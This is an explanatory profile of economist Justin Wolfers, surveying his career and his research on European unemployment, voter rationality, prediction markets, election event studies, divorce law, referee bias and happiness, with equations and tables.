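# Justin Wolfers: career, research and public views

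## Sydney, the Reserve Bank of Australia and Harvard, 1991 to 2001

Justin Wolfers is an Australian-American economist who teaches economics and public policy at the University of Michigan. Many people outside academic economics know him from his *New York Times* columns, from radio and television, or from the introductory textbook he wrote with the economist Betsey Stevenson. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund named him among 25 economists under 45 who were shaping how people think about the global economy.

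### Sydney

Wolfers attended James Ruse Agricultural High School in Sydney from 1985 to 1990, and credits an economics teacher there as an early influence. He started at the University of Sydney in 1991, and recalls in *Biographical Information* that he won its Giant Twister championship on the first day.

Wolfers's curriculum vitae lists majors in economics, law and computer science, first class honours, and the University Medal for the top student in the graduating class of 1994. The Economic Society of Australia gave him a prize in the same year. The university also employed him in 1994 as an associate lecturer in introductory economics, and he returned twenty years later as a visiting professor.

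In 1995 Wolfers joined the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, as an economist analysing developments in the labour market. The bank sets the official interest rate and tries to keep inflation low without putting people out of work, so it needs some idea of how far unemployment can fall before wages and prices start rising faster. His CV lists the job from 1995 to 2001 and a Reserve Bank Post-Graduate Study Award from 1997 to 2001, the years of his doctorate.

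### Harvard

Wolfers moved to Harvard in September 1997 and finished his PhD in June 2001, earning a master's degree along the way. He held a Fulbright scholarship throughout, a Frank Knox Fellowship for the first two years, and a Menzies Fellowship in 1997.

Wolfers wrote his dissertation, "Essays in State Political Economy", under four advisers. Lawrence Katz is a labour economist, and Olivier Blanchard, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a macroeconomist. Christopher Jencks is a sociologist who studies inequality, and Alberto Alesina worked on how politics shapes economic policy. Wolfers also joined a Harvard training programme in inequality and social policy, and in his last year he developed a new class on the economics of marriage and divorce.

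From 1998 to 2000 he worked as a research assistant to Blanchard and to Greg Mankiw, another macroeconomist, and he later published with both. He did this work at Harvard, MIT and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of academic economists who keep their university posts. The NBER is best known for its working papers, which circulate new research to other economists long before a journal publishes it. The papers are meant for discussion and comment and have not been peer-reviewed, according to the standard notice on their covers (for example, on *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, Charles and Stephens, 2011). Wolfers became a faculty research fellow of the NBER in 2003 and a research associate in 2009.

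Think tanks, which study public policy and try to inform it, have a similar arrangement. A resident fellow works at the think tank, often on leave from a university, while a non-resident senior fellow contributes while keeping a main job elsewhere. Wolfers has held both positions at the Brookings Institution in Washington.

### Shocks, institutions and European unemployment

Wolfers's best-known work from his Harvard years is *The Role of Shocks and Institutions in the Rise of European Unemployment*, a paper written with Blanchard. It came out as an NBER working paper in August 1999 and appeared in the *Economic Journal* (volume 110, issue 462) in 2000.

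Unemployment in Europe was so low in the 1960s that economists talked of a miracle, as Blanchard (2004) recalls in *Explaining European Unemployment*. It then rose through the 1970s and 1980s. In *Labor Market Institutions and Unemployment*, Glyn, Baker and colleagues (2003) put the average rate across 19 rich countries at 2.1 per cent in the early 1960s and 8.8 per cent in the early 1990s. Differences between countries also widened, with the standard deviation rising from 1.7 to 4.1 points.

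Economists had two explanations for unemployment, and each accounted for about half of the facts. One was that economic shocks had caused it. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s while workers still expected the old pay rises, and in the 1980s higher real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) discouraged investment. But these shocks were similar in most countries, including Spain and Portugal, yet Spain ended up with mass unemployment and Portugal avoided it.

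The other explanation was labour market institutions such as generous unemployment benefits, strict rules on dismissal and high taxes on labour. These differ between countries, but most were already in place in the 1960s, when unemployment was low.

Blanchard and Wolfers proposed that a bad shock does more damage, and for longer, in countries with unfavourable institutions. To test this, they assembled data on 20 countries (15 in Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand) and measured eight institutions in each. The data covered eight periods, each five years long except the last, which ended in 1996.

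Their first test does not require anyone to say what the shocks were. It assumes only that all the countries faced the same ones. In the form in which Bertola (2016) restates it in *European Unemployment Revisited*, with the letters slightly changed, the equation is:

$$U_{ct} = a_c + d_t\Bigl(1 + \sum_i \beta_i I_{ic}\Bigr) + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

$U_{ct}$ is the unemployment rate in country $c$ and period $t$, $a_c$ is a constant for each country, and $d_t$ is the common shock in each period. $I_{ic}$ is the country's score on institution $i$, measured as its difference from the sample average, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the unexplained remainder. For a country with average institutions, every term in the sum is zero, so its unemployment follows $d_t$. If $\beta_i$ is positive, the shock has a larger effect on a country that scores above average on institution $i$.

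*The Economist* reported the results of a draft in *A shocking error* (1999). Unemployment would have risen by 7.2 percentage points since 1960 in a country with average institutions. The rise would have been twice as large under the strictest employment protection as under the laxest, and nearly five times as large with the most generous benefits as with the least generous. The magazine also reported a fourfold difference for wage bargaining but reversed its direction. In the estimates, unemployment rose less where unions and employers coordinated wage bargaining across the economy.

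Bertola, who wrote for a conference in Blanchard's honour, re-ran the equation on the original data and then on more recent data alone:

| Institution | Estimate, original data | Estimate, recent data only |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit level relative to wages | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Length of benefits | 0.21 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Active labour market policy (reversed) | 0.02 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Employment protection | 0.05 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
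| Tax wedge (gap between labour cost and take-home pay) | 0.02 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Share of workers under union agreements | 0.09 (n.s.) | 1.25 (n.s.) |
| Share of workers in unions | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Coordination of wage bargaining (reversed) | 0.30 | 1.52 |

Here "n.s." marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 10 per cent level. "Reversed" means a high score indicates *little* coordination, or little spending on training and job placement. The institutions are measured in different units, so you can't judge their relative importance by comparing the sizes of their estimates.

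In the original data, the bracket equals 1 + 0.30 for a country that is one unit less coordinated than average and average in everything else. Its unemployment rises by 7.2 × 1.30, or a little over 9 points. With one unit more coordination than average, the rise is about 5 points.

The second test replaces the unknown common shock with three measured ones, which can differ between countries:

$$U_{ct} = a_c + \Bigl(\sum_j \gamma_j S_{jct}\Bigr)\Bigl(1 + \sum_i \beta_i I_{ic}\Bigr) + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

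The shocks $S_{jct}$ are the slowdown in productivity growth, the real interest rate, and a shift in firms' demand for labour, which shows up as a fall in workers' share of national income. In Bertola's re-estimates on the original data, the shocks and country constants, without the institutions, account for 66 per cent of the variation in unemployment. Letting institutions magnify the shocks raises that to 91 per cent. Extra coefficients always improve the fit somewhat, but with 131 observations, eight of them would not improve it this much by chance.

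Blanchard and Wolfers (1999), in the working paper version, suggested that institutions have this effect because they determine how much the unemployed affect the wages that firms and workers set. Blanchard (2001) explained the argument in *Lecture 3. Labor market institutions, sclerosis, and shocks*. Some institutions make each spell of unemployment longer, so a shock leaves more people out of work for a long time. Firms prefer applicants who lost their jobs recently, and some of the long-term unemployed stop looking. They no longer compete for jobs, so wages don't fall and unemployment stays high. Blanchard said that regressions of this kind can't establish the mechanism, and he found the direct evidence for it indecisive.

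Blanchard and Wolfers were also cautious about the estimates. They had chosen among many possible measures of institutions, knowing what they hoped to find, and they raised the worry about data mining themselves. Results sometimes depended on a single country. The most serious problem was that they used one fixed score per country for most institutions, and when they substituted a benefit measure that changed over the years, the effects of benefit levels, employment protection, taxes and union membership all lost significance. Glyn and colleagues, who began as declared sceptics, point out that only coordination held up in every version. On whether further reform would cut unemployment, Blanchard and Wolfers wrote that the poor results with changing institutions "make us reluctant to push this position strongly".

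According to Bertola, the fixed scores date from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when unemployment was already high. Governments sometimes respond to high unemployment by making benefits more generous, and Glyn and colleagues cite evidence of this for Belgium, France and Italy. A score taken late in the period could therefore partly reflect the unemployment it is meant to explain.

Later researchers reached different conclusions. Stephen Nickell, a British labour economist, used better data on how institutions had changed to argue that those changes mattered more than Blanchard and Wolfers had allowed. Blanchard conceded in 2004 that this might well be right. Baccaro and Rei, in *Institutional Determinants of Unemployment in OECD Countries*, compared several statistical methods and found little robust evidence that institutions raise unemployment, either directly or by magnifying shocks.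 They also found little support for the opposite, pro-regulation view.

Bertola's update is probably the fairest test, since it keeps the original design and adds years of data that were not available in 1999. In the recent data alone, most of the institutional effects fade in both equations. The productivity effect changes sign, so slower productivity growth goes with lower unemployment. The interaction between shocks and institutions describes the period from the 1960s to the mid-1990s well, but it looks much less like a general law of labour markets. Wage-bargaining coordination is the one institution whose effect has survived most of the checks.

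### Are voters rational?

The other early paper is about elections rather than labour markets, and it would fit the title of the dissertation. In *Are Voters Rational?*, Wolfers (2002) asked whether Americans reward state governors for good luck. He issued it as a working paper after moving to Stanford, and his CV still lists it as one, with an invitation from the *Review of Economics and Statistics* to revise and resubmit.

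The argument starts from a standard theory of how to pay or keep an agent. Voters want to re-elect competent governors and remove bad ones. The state of the economy is some evidence of competence, but it also reflects a lot of noise that no governor controls. A rational voter should filter out the noise. Otherwise incompetent governors stay in office through luck, and governors have less reason to work hard. The test is whether economic swings that a governor could not have caused change the vote.

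Leigh and Wolfers (2002) described the study for general readers in *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, written for the November 2002 elections. Andrew Leigh was then a doctoral student at Harvard. The data covered every election for governor since the Second World War.

Voters did well on the simplest test, judging their state's economy against the national one and showing no general tendency to throw out governors in a national downturn. Wolfers did not count this as full rationality, because voters could get the same result with a rule of thumb, subtracting national growth from state growth. Suppose a state's economy usually swings twice as far as the nation's. If the nation grows by an extra 1 per cent, the state will grow by an extra 2 per cent whatever the governor does. A voter using the rule would still credit the governor with 1 per cent that was luck.

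Wolfers found evidence of that mistake in the harder tests. In states whose economies follow the national cycle unusually closely, voters re-elected incumbents during national booms and removed them in recessions. Oil provided a cleaner test because no governor sets the world price. Voters in oil-producing states tended to keep their governors when the price rose and the state boomed, and to vote them out when it fell. Manufacturing states, which buy oil, showed the reverse pattern.

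Wolfers concluded that voters are "quasi-rational", meaning that they correct for the obvious influences but miss the subtler ones. Leigh and Wolfers linked this to the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for attributing events to the person in charge and neglecting the circumstances. They thought company boards make the same mistake when they pay chief executives for a good year that management did little to bring about.

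Other researchers have since disputed the inference, though not the finding. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) accept that outside shocks change incumbents' fortunes, but argue that this should happen even if voters are perfectly rational, because a shock changes what voters can learn about the incumbent. A collapse in the oil price might reveal how a governor handles a shrinking budget, for example, and a boom might hide poor management. On that argument, the link between oil prices and re-election is not enough to show that voters made a mistake, because one would also need to know what they learned about the governor.

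## Stanford and Wharton: research on prediction markets and divorce law, 2001 to 2012

Wolfers left Harvard in 2001 to become an assistant professor at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. In 2004 he moved to Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, where he became an associate professor with tenure in 2008. He stayed until 2012, spending the last academic year as a visitor at Princeton. His CV lists a Wharton teaching award, labeled "Tough, but we'll thank you in 5 years", that he won three times.

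Wolfers had two main co-authors in these years. He studied prediction markets with Eric Zitzewitz, who was then at Stanford and later at Dartmouth College. He and Betsey Stevenson studied divorce and, at Wharton, began research on happiness.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, people usually read the price as a 60 per cent chance that the candidate will win.

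*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) surveyed what economists knew about such markets. It opened with the row that began in July 2003, when news broke that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was planning a market in geopolitical risks. Critics called it "terrorism futures" and the agency dropped it. The betting exchange Tradesports then listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, the DARPA official at the centre of the row, was out by the end of August. Early prices implied a 40 per cent chance. On 31 July the price jumped to about $80 within minutes of the first reports that he would resign, hours before most people had heard. It closed at $96 on the day he submitted his resignation.

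The survey distinguishes three designs of contract, using the 2000 presidential candidate Al Gore as its example:

| Contract | How it works | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | Pays $1 if Gore wins the popular vote | Probability of the event |
| Index | Pays $1 for each percentage point of Gore's vote | Mean forecast of the vote share |
| Spread | Costs $1 and pays $2 if Gore's share exceeds a cutoff, which traders set by bidding | Median forecast of the vote share |

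The spread contract reveals a median because doubling your money is a fair bet only if the result is equally likely to fall on either side of the cutoff. An exchange can also offer several winner-takes-all contracts, on 48 per cent of the vote, 49 per cent and so on. Together, their prices show traders' central forecast and their uncertainty about it.

The best evidence on accuracy came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. In the week before each presidential election from 1988 to 2000, its prices missed the candidates' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Gallup's final polls missed by 2.1 points. A later comparison covered 964 polls and one more election, and the market was closer to the result 74 per cent of the time, according to Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem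 in Prediction Markets?*

Polls are a fairly weak benchmark, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledged. A poll records opinion on the day, and anyone can improve on it by allowing for the usual ways opinion shifts before an election. The markets were no more accurate than professional forecasters. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank ran a market in forthcoming economic statistics, and over 16 months its forecasts of the change in US employment missed by 72,200 jobs on average, compared with 71,100 for the average forecast of about 50 professionals.

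Small markets inside companies gave more striking results. One at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the firm's own process. Another at Siemens correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the firm's planning tools suggested the deadline could be met. Both markets had only 20 to 60 traders, and the firms had to subsidise traders to take part.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also described cases in which market prices are inaccurate. Traders tend to pay too much for long shots. In July 2003, with the S&P 500 share index at 985, Tradesports had bids of $5 for a contract that would pay $100 if the index ended the year below 600. Prices in the much larger Chicago options market implied that the contract was worth about $1. Markets also can't collect information that nobody has. Traders were as wrong as the general public about whether weapons of mass destruction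 would be found in Iraq.

Contracts that pay only if a condition holds are harder to interpret. In January 2004 the Iowa exchange offered contracts on each party's vote share that paid out only if a named Democrat won the nomination. For John Edwards, the Democratic contract cost 8.2 cents and the Republican one 6.6 cents. Someone who bought both would receive $1 if Edwards became the nominee, so traders gave him a 14.8 per cent chance of that. Dividing 8.2 by 14.8 gives an expected vote share of 55.4 per cent if he were the nominee, against 50.1 per cent for John Kerry.

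Wolfers and Zitzewitz warned that these markets don't solve the problem of telling correlation from causation. It looks as if the party should have picked Edwards, but traders may have thought that he could overtake Kerry only by proving to be an exceptional politician, who would then do well in November too. The price would reflect the circumstances in which he won the nomination as well as the effect of nominating him.

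Distant events cause another difficulty. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents expects to make 10 cents whether it settles tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the money could earn more elsewhere. Kalshi and Polymarket, now the two largest prediction markets, have responded by paying interest on open positions, Kalshi from October 2024 and Polymarket from September 2025. Maresca tested paying interest in simulated markets where AI language models traded. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of bias, and interest removed about 83 per cent of the resulting loss of accuracy. An earlier study of real trades found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Language models tend to trade more rationally than people, so the simulation may understate the problem.

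### Prices as probabilities

In March 2004, Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, complained that evidence that prediction market prices forecast well doesn't explain why they should. He named an earlier paper by Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz among those that hadn't explained this. Wolfers and Zitzewitz supplied a derivation in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006).

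They assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. Take a trader with wealth $y$ who believes the event has probability $q$. A contract that pays $1 costs $p$. If the trader buys $x$ contracts, wealth rises to $y + x(1-p)$ if the event happens and falls to $y - xp$ if it doesn't. The trader chooses $x$ to maximise

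$$q\log\bigl(y + x(1-p)\bigr) + (1-q)\log(y - xp)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{y + x(1-p)} = \frac{(1-q)p}{y - xp}$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{y(q-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

The trader buys when their belief, $q$, is above the price and sells when it is below. The size of the trade is proportional to the trader's wealth and to the gap between $q$ and the price.

For every contract that someone buys, someone else must sell one, so the trades of all the traders must add up to zero. The denominator $p(1-p)$ is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves $\sum_j y_j(q_j - p) = 0$, or

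$$p = \frac{\sum_j y_j q_j}{\sum_j y_j}$$

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose traders with $300 between them believe the probability is 0.5, and a trader with $100 believes it is 0.7. The price is (300 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.7) / 400 = 0.55. At that price the optimist wants to buy about 61 contracts and the others want to sell about 61. If wealth and beliefs are unrelated across a large group of traders, the price equals the simple average. If accurate traders have grown richer over time, the weighted average may be a better forecast than the simple one.

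Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, had instead assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit, so each one stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of $p$, a trader with a budget of $y$ can buy $y/p$ contracts on the event or $y/(1-p)$ contracts against it. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the two sides balance only when the share of traders whose belief exceeds the price equals the price.

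That condition only loosely constrains the average belief. At a price of 0.75, three-quarters of the traders have beliefs above 0.75. The average could be as low as about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75) if they are all just above 0.75 and the rest are at zero, or as high as about 0.94 if they are certain of the event and the rest are just below 0.75. In general, at a price of $p$, the average lies between $p^2$ and $2p - p^2$. Manski's example was a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003, which traded at 0.75 in October 2002.

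Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had picked the worst case, since few people bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. When they replaced logarithmic utility with other common assumptions about risk aversion, and spread beliefs over a range of 10 percentage points, the price usually stayed within one percentage point of the average belief. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, had also attributed the puzzle to risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs.

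They then looked for data on what people believed. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush traded at 0.55, while polls found that about 62 per cent of people thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which distributions of belief could produce both numbers. The average belief was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every assumption they tried, including Manski's. They also used 1.4 million probability forecasts from an American football contest, where prices were again close to the average belief.

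This is good but indirect evidence against the wide bounds. The election calculation assumes the public had the same beliefs as the traders, and most people in the football contest were not setting the market price. Prices near 0.5 are also the easiest case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz advised more caution when prices are close to 0 or 1, when traders disagree widely, or when they can't trade freely.

Later theory has shown that the relationship between prices and traders' beliefs depends heavily on the assumption about risk. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, studied markets where traders deal repeatedly with an automated market maker. With exponential utility, another standard assumption, the price settles at the geometric mean of beliefs rather than the ordinary average.

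Economists who use prediction market prices to measure what investors expect, as Wolfers did in his work on elections, need to know how those prices relate to average beliefs. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because a price only has to forecast well and need not match the average belief. That objection is fair if prices are used only to forecast.

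Wolfers also advised prediction market companies. His CV lists advisory roles at HedgeStreet (2004 to 2008), Protrade Sports (2005 to 2007), NewsFutures and the Washington Stock Exchange (both 2005 to 2009) and Crowdcast (2007 to 2010), but not which of them paid him. He sat on the board of the Prediction Markets Industry Association from 2007 to 2010. These ties gave him an interest in the industry's success, but the strongest evidence in the 2004 survey came from a university-run exchange. From 2013 to 2016 he advised the Good Judgment Project, a research project that recruited volunteers to forecast world events.

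### Elections and share prices

After examining how the economy affects elections in his study of governors, Wolfers used event studies to estimate how elections affect the economy. Event studies infer an event's effect from how asset prices move when news of it arrives.

If share prices rise along with a president's chances of re-election, it is hard to tell whether investors like the president or a strong economy is helping both. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz avoided this problem in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (2006, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2007) by studying an accident on election day in 2004. At about 3 p.m., leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that Bush was losing to Kerry. A contract paying $10 if Bush won fell from $5.50 to $3, and share prices dropped by nearly 1 per cent. As the real votes came in, the contract climbed to $9.50 by midnight and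 shares rose by 1.5 per cent. There was little other news that evening, and the economy had not changed.

Snowberg and colleagues compared the two sets of prices every 10 or 30 minutes and estimated that shares were worth 1.5 to 2 per cent more under Bush than under Kerry. They also estimated that under Bush, interest rates on ten-year government bonds were 0.11 to 0.12 percentage points higher, oil cost $0.60 to $1.60 more a barrel, and the dollar was stronger. They thought investors expected Bush to spend more or tax less.

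When Snowberg and colleagues used daily prices from the 17 months before the election instead, the apparent effect on shares was about ten times as large. The apparent effect on oil changed sign, probably because cheap oil helped Bush's chances. They also studied elections since 1880 and found that electing a Republican raised share prices by 2 to 3 per cent. They cautioned that higher share prices don't necessarily mean that people are better off, since a policy can favour shareholders at the expense of workers or future taxpayers.

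The same approach led to a public forecast in 2016. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2016), in *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?*, studied the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, on 26 September. During the debate Clinton's price on the betting exchange Betfair rose from 63 to 69 cents, and contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 rose by 0.71 per cent. Before an election the index should be an average of its values under each winner:

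$$S = P\,S_C + (1-P)\,S_T$$

Here $P$ is Clinton's chance of winning, $S_C$ is the value of the index if Clinton wins, and $S_T$ is its value if Trump wins. If the debate changed only $P$, the change in the index equals the change in $P$ times $(S_C - S_T)$. Dividing 0.71 per cent by 0.06 gives a gap of about 12 per cent.

The movement was unlikely to be chance. Since 2010 the index had typically moved by about 0.18 per cent in the same two hours on Monday evenings, and by more than 0.71 per cent on only 1.2 per cent of those evenings. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that a Trump victory would reduce the value of American, British and Asian shares by 10 to 15 per cent, and that of the Mexican peso by 25 per cent.

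The 12 per cent is the gap between the index's value if Clinton won and its value if Trump won. Prices already allowed for some chance of a Trump victory, so the fall if he won would be smaller. By their figures, the index stood at 2,150 after the debate and would be worth 1,975 under Trump, a fall of about 8 per cent. The fall would be larger if Clinton's lead grew, because a Trump victory would then be more of a surprise.

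Trump won on 8 November. Share prices fell sharply that night, as the forecast had implied, but began to recover from about 2 a.m., and American shares closed higher the next day. In *Markets were wary of a Trump presidency. What changed?*, Zitzewitz (2016) reports that the S&P 500 was about 2.5 per cent above its pre-election level by early December. That is roughly the rise the earlier research would have predicted for an ordinary Republican.

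Zitzewitz suggested that investors had changed their minds about which of Trump's promises he would keep. Infrastructure spending was the only policy priority Trump mentioned in his victory speech, and the recovery in shares may have made tax cuts easier to pass. Other prices fit this account. Interest rates on 30-year government bonds rose from 2.63 to 2.88 per cent on the Wednesday, their largest daily rise since 1996, while Latin American and East Asian shares and currencies stayed down. Zitzewitz also pointed out that overnight traders are only a sample of investors. In the previous eight years the index had moved by 3 per cent or more after hours on 30 days, and about a fifth of those moves had vanished by the next day's close.

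In *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies* (2018), Wolfers and Zitzewitz treated the episode as a warning about their own method. Four separate events before the election had pointed to a fall of 11 per cent: the debate, the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape of Trump, and two letters from the FBI director James Comey. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had listed these events for *What Can We Learn From Financial Market Responses to the 2016 Election?* (2018), an American Economic Association conference session that Wolfers chaired.

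They concluded that "today's event study may not reveal tomorrow's market expectation". A standard error measures how much prices move for other reasons, but not the risk that investors will later reassess the event itself. The agreement among the four estimates was less reassuring than it seemed, because they all depended on what investors believed about Trump that autumn, and those beliefs could change together.

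### Divorce law

Until the 1970s, a husband or wife in most American states could block a divorce. States then began to allow unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Divorce rates rose steeply in the same years, and many people blamed the new laws.

There is an economic argument that the laws should make no difference to whether couples divorce. If a couple can bargain freely, they will stay together whenever the marriage is worth more to the two of them than divorce. The new rule shifts the burden of making concessions from the spouse who wants to leave, who needed the other's agreement under the old rule, to the spouse who wants to stay.

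Wolfers tested this in the *American Economic Review* in 2006 by comparing states that changed their laws with states that didn't, and early reformers with late ones. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, used his data to explain the method. Its simplest form is

$$Y_{st} = \tau D_{st} + \gamma_s + \lambda_t + \eta_{st}$$

$Y_{st}$ is the number of divorces per 1,000 people in state $s$ and year $t$, and $D_{st}$ is 1 once the state allows unilateral divorce and 0 before. The term $\gamma_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, $\lambda_t$ for changes that affect the whole country, and $\eta_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder. The effect of the law is $\tau$. The comparison works only if divorce rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reforms. It would fail, for example, if states changed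 their laws because divorce was already rising faster there.

On data from 1958 to 1998, this equation gives an effect of −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, too small to distinguish from zero. But when Abadie and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each year before and after a reform, they found that divorces rose by about 0.3 per 1,000 for the first seven years. The effect then dropped quickly and turned negative after nine years, and divorces ended about 0.4 per 1,000 below the level expected without the reform. The likely explanation is that couples whom the old law had kept together separated soon after the change, leaving fewer unhappy marriages.

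Wolfers's original article had reached much the same conclusion, finding a rise that lasted about a decade and then largely reversed. He also explained why earlier researchers had disagreed. In 1998, Leora Friedberg had found a lasting increase after allowing each state's divorce rate to follow its own trend. Wolfers showed that those trends partly captured the response to the law itself.

In either version, the laws explain only a small part of the rise in divorce. The national rate rose from about three per 1,000 people in the late 1960s to more than five by 1980. Even if the temporary increase of 0.3 had applied in every state, it would account for roughly a seventh of that rise.

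In a 2006 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Stevenson and Wolfers studied how unilateral divorce laws affected people within marriages. A spouse who can divorce without the other's consent has a stronger position even without leaving, and an abusive partner has more reason to stop. By comparing states that changed their laws at different times, they found that suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent after the reforms, with no clear change among men. Domestic violence fell by roughly 30 per cent, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10 per cent.

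The suicide result is the firmest, because death records cover every state and year. The domestic violence estimate relies on two national surveys, from 1976 and 1985, which are too few to check whether trends already differed between states. The murder estimate was only suggestive. These effects still matter for judging the reforms, since a law can change many marriages without much lasting effect on the number of divorces.

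### Referees

Wolfers also used sport to study discrimination. With Joseph Price, he examined 13 seasons of National Basketball Association games, from 1991 to 2004. The race of the referees varied between games for reasons unrelated to the players, so Wolfers and Price could compare the same player under different crews. Players had up to 4 per cent fewer fouls called against them, and scored up to 2.5 per cent more points, when the referees were of their own race.

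The study became public in 2007 and drew wide press coverage. The NBA disputed it. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2010. In a 2018 follow-up with Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers found that the bias had continued until the press coverage and then disappeared. They thought awareness of the bias had changed referees' behavior, since the league told them it had not retrained referees or changed their incentives in response.

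## Michigan, Brookings, newspaper columns and a textbook, 2012 to 2023

In 2012 Wolfers and Stevenson, his partner and co-author, left Wharton for the University of Michigan. In July the Ford School (2012), Michigan's school of public policy, said both would join during the coming academic year, and its newsletter welcomed them in October. Press accounts also date the move to autumn 2012, but Wolfers's CV lists his professorships in economics and public policy as starting in January 2013.

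He spent much of the next three years in Washington, where Stevenson served on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Faculty Affiliates* page. His CV lists no Michigan courses before 2015. Since then he has taught introductory microeconomics to classes of 450 and a core course for master's students in public policy. The master's students rated him 3.9 out of 5 in the first year and 4.7 two years later.

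### Policy posts

| Institution | Role | Dates | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | Non-resident senior fellow | From March 2009 | Current |
| Brookings Institution | Resident or visiting fellow | 2010–11 and 2013–14 | Ended |
| *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* | Editor | 2009–2015 | Ended |
| Peterson Institute for International Economics | Senior fellow, resident for the first year | From September 2014 | Current, non-resident |
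| Congressional Budget Office | Member of advisory panel | 2014–2018 | Ended |
| University of Sydney | Visiting professor | From February 2014 | Probably ended |

The *Brookings Papers* is the Brookings Institution's main economics journal. Other economists criticise each paper at the journal's conferences, and the journal prints their comments alongside it. Wolfers edited it with David Romer, a macroeconomist at the University of California, Berkeley, and kept the job when he returned to Washington in 2013 for an appointment that Brookings said would last 13 months.

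At the Peterson Institute, which specialises in international economics, he worked on American wages. In 2015 he and six others wrote a briefing on when it makes economic sense for employers to raise low pay, and he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on job creation. A panel of outside economists advises the Congressional Budget Office on the non-partisan forecasts and cost estimates it gives Congress.

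The Sydney post involved short visits. He went there for a one-month sabbatical in 2016, according to the University of Sydney's *Everyone's favourite economist* (2016). His CV and his Brookings page still list a Sydney affiliation, but neither is up to date. A 2026 biography from NMHC, an association of American apartment owners and managers, lists him as visiting the University of New South Wales instead. He is still a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings and Peterson, according to the same biography. He remains a Michigan professor, although the Ford School has listed him as on sabbatical leave.

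### Does money buy happiness?

Stevenson and Wolfers began their best-known joint research at Wharton and continued it at Michigan. It concerns the Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin. In 1974 he claimed that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans had become no happier between 1946 and 1970, while the country grew much richer. One common explanation is that people compare their income with their neighbours', so economic growth that raises everyone's pay together does little for happiness.

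Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, had far more data than Easterlin had in 1974. The Gallup World Poll had recently asked people in more than 130 countries to place their lives on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best. Other surveys covered fewer countries but went back decades. The basic equation is

$$W = \alpha + \beta \log Y + \varepsilon$$

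$W$ is well-being, measured in standard deviations, $Y$ is income, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the answer. As with logarithmic utility, equal percentage changes count equally, so an extra $1,000 a year goes with about ten times as large a gain for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000. The line is roughly straight when income is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but it flattens as people get richer when income is plotted in dollars, which can make it look as if money has stopped mattering.

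Between countries, $\beta$ was about 0.4, so a country with twice the income would be about 0.28 standard deviations happier (0.4 × log 2). Comparisons of richer and poorer people within the same country gave broadly similar estimates. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded from this similarity that absolute income matters a good deal, and comparisons with other people matter less. If only relative income mattered, rich people would be happier than their poorer neighbours, but rich countries would be no happier than poor ones.

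Stevenson and Wolfers also found that people usually become happier as their country's economy grows, though the evidence for this is weaker. Few surveys have asked the same question for decades, and small changes in wording can obscure the trend. Japan was a standard example of growth without rising happiness until they showed that its main survey had changed its questions several times. Within periods when the wording stayed the same, satisfaction had mostly risen with the economy.

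The United States does fit the paradox. Average income rose from about $20,000 in 1972 to $42,000 while happiness hardly moved, according to Reason's *Can Money Buy Happiness?*. In a 2009 paper, Stevenson and Wolfers found that American women became less happy over roughly that period, while men's happiness changed little.

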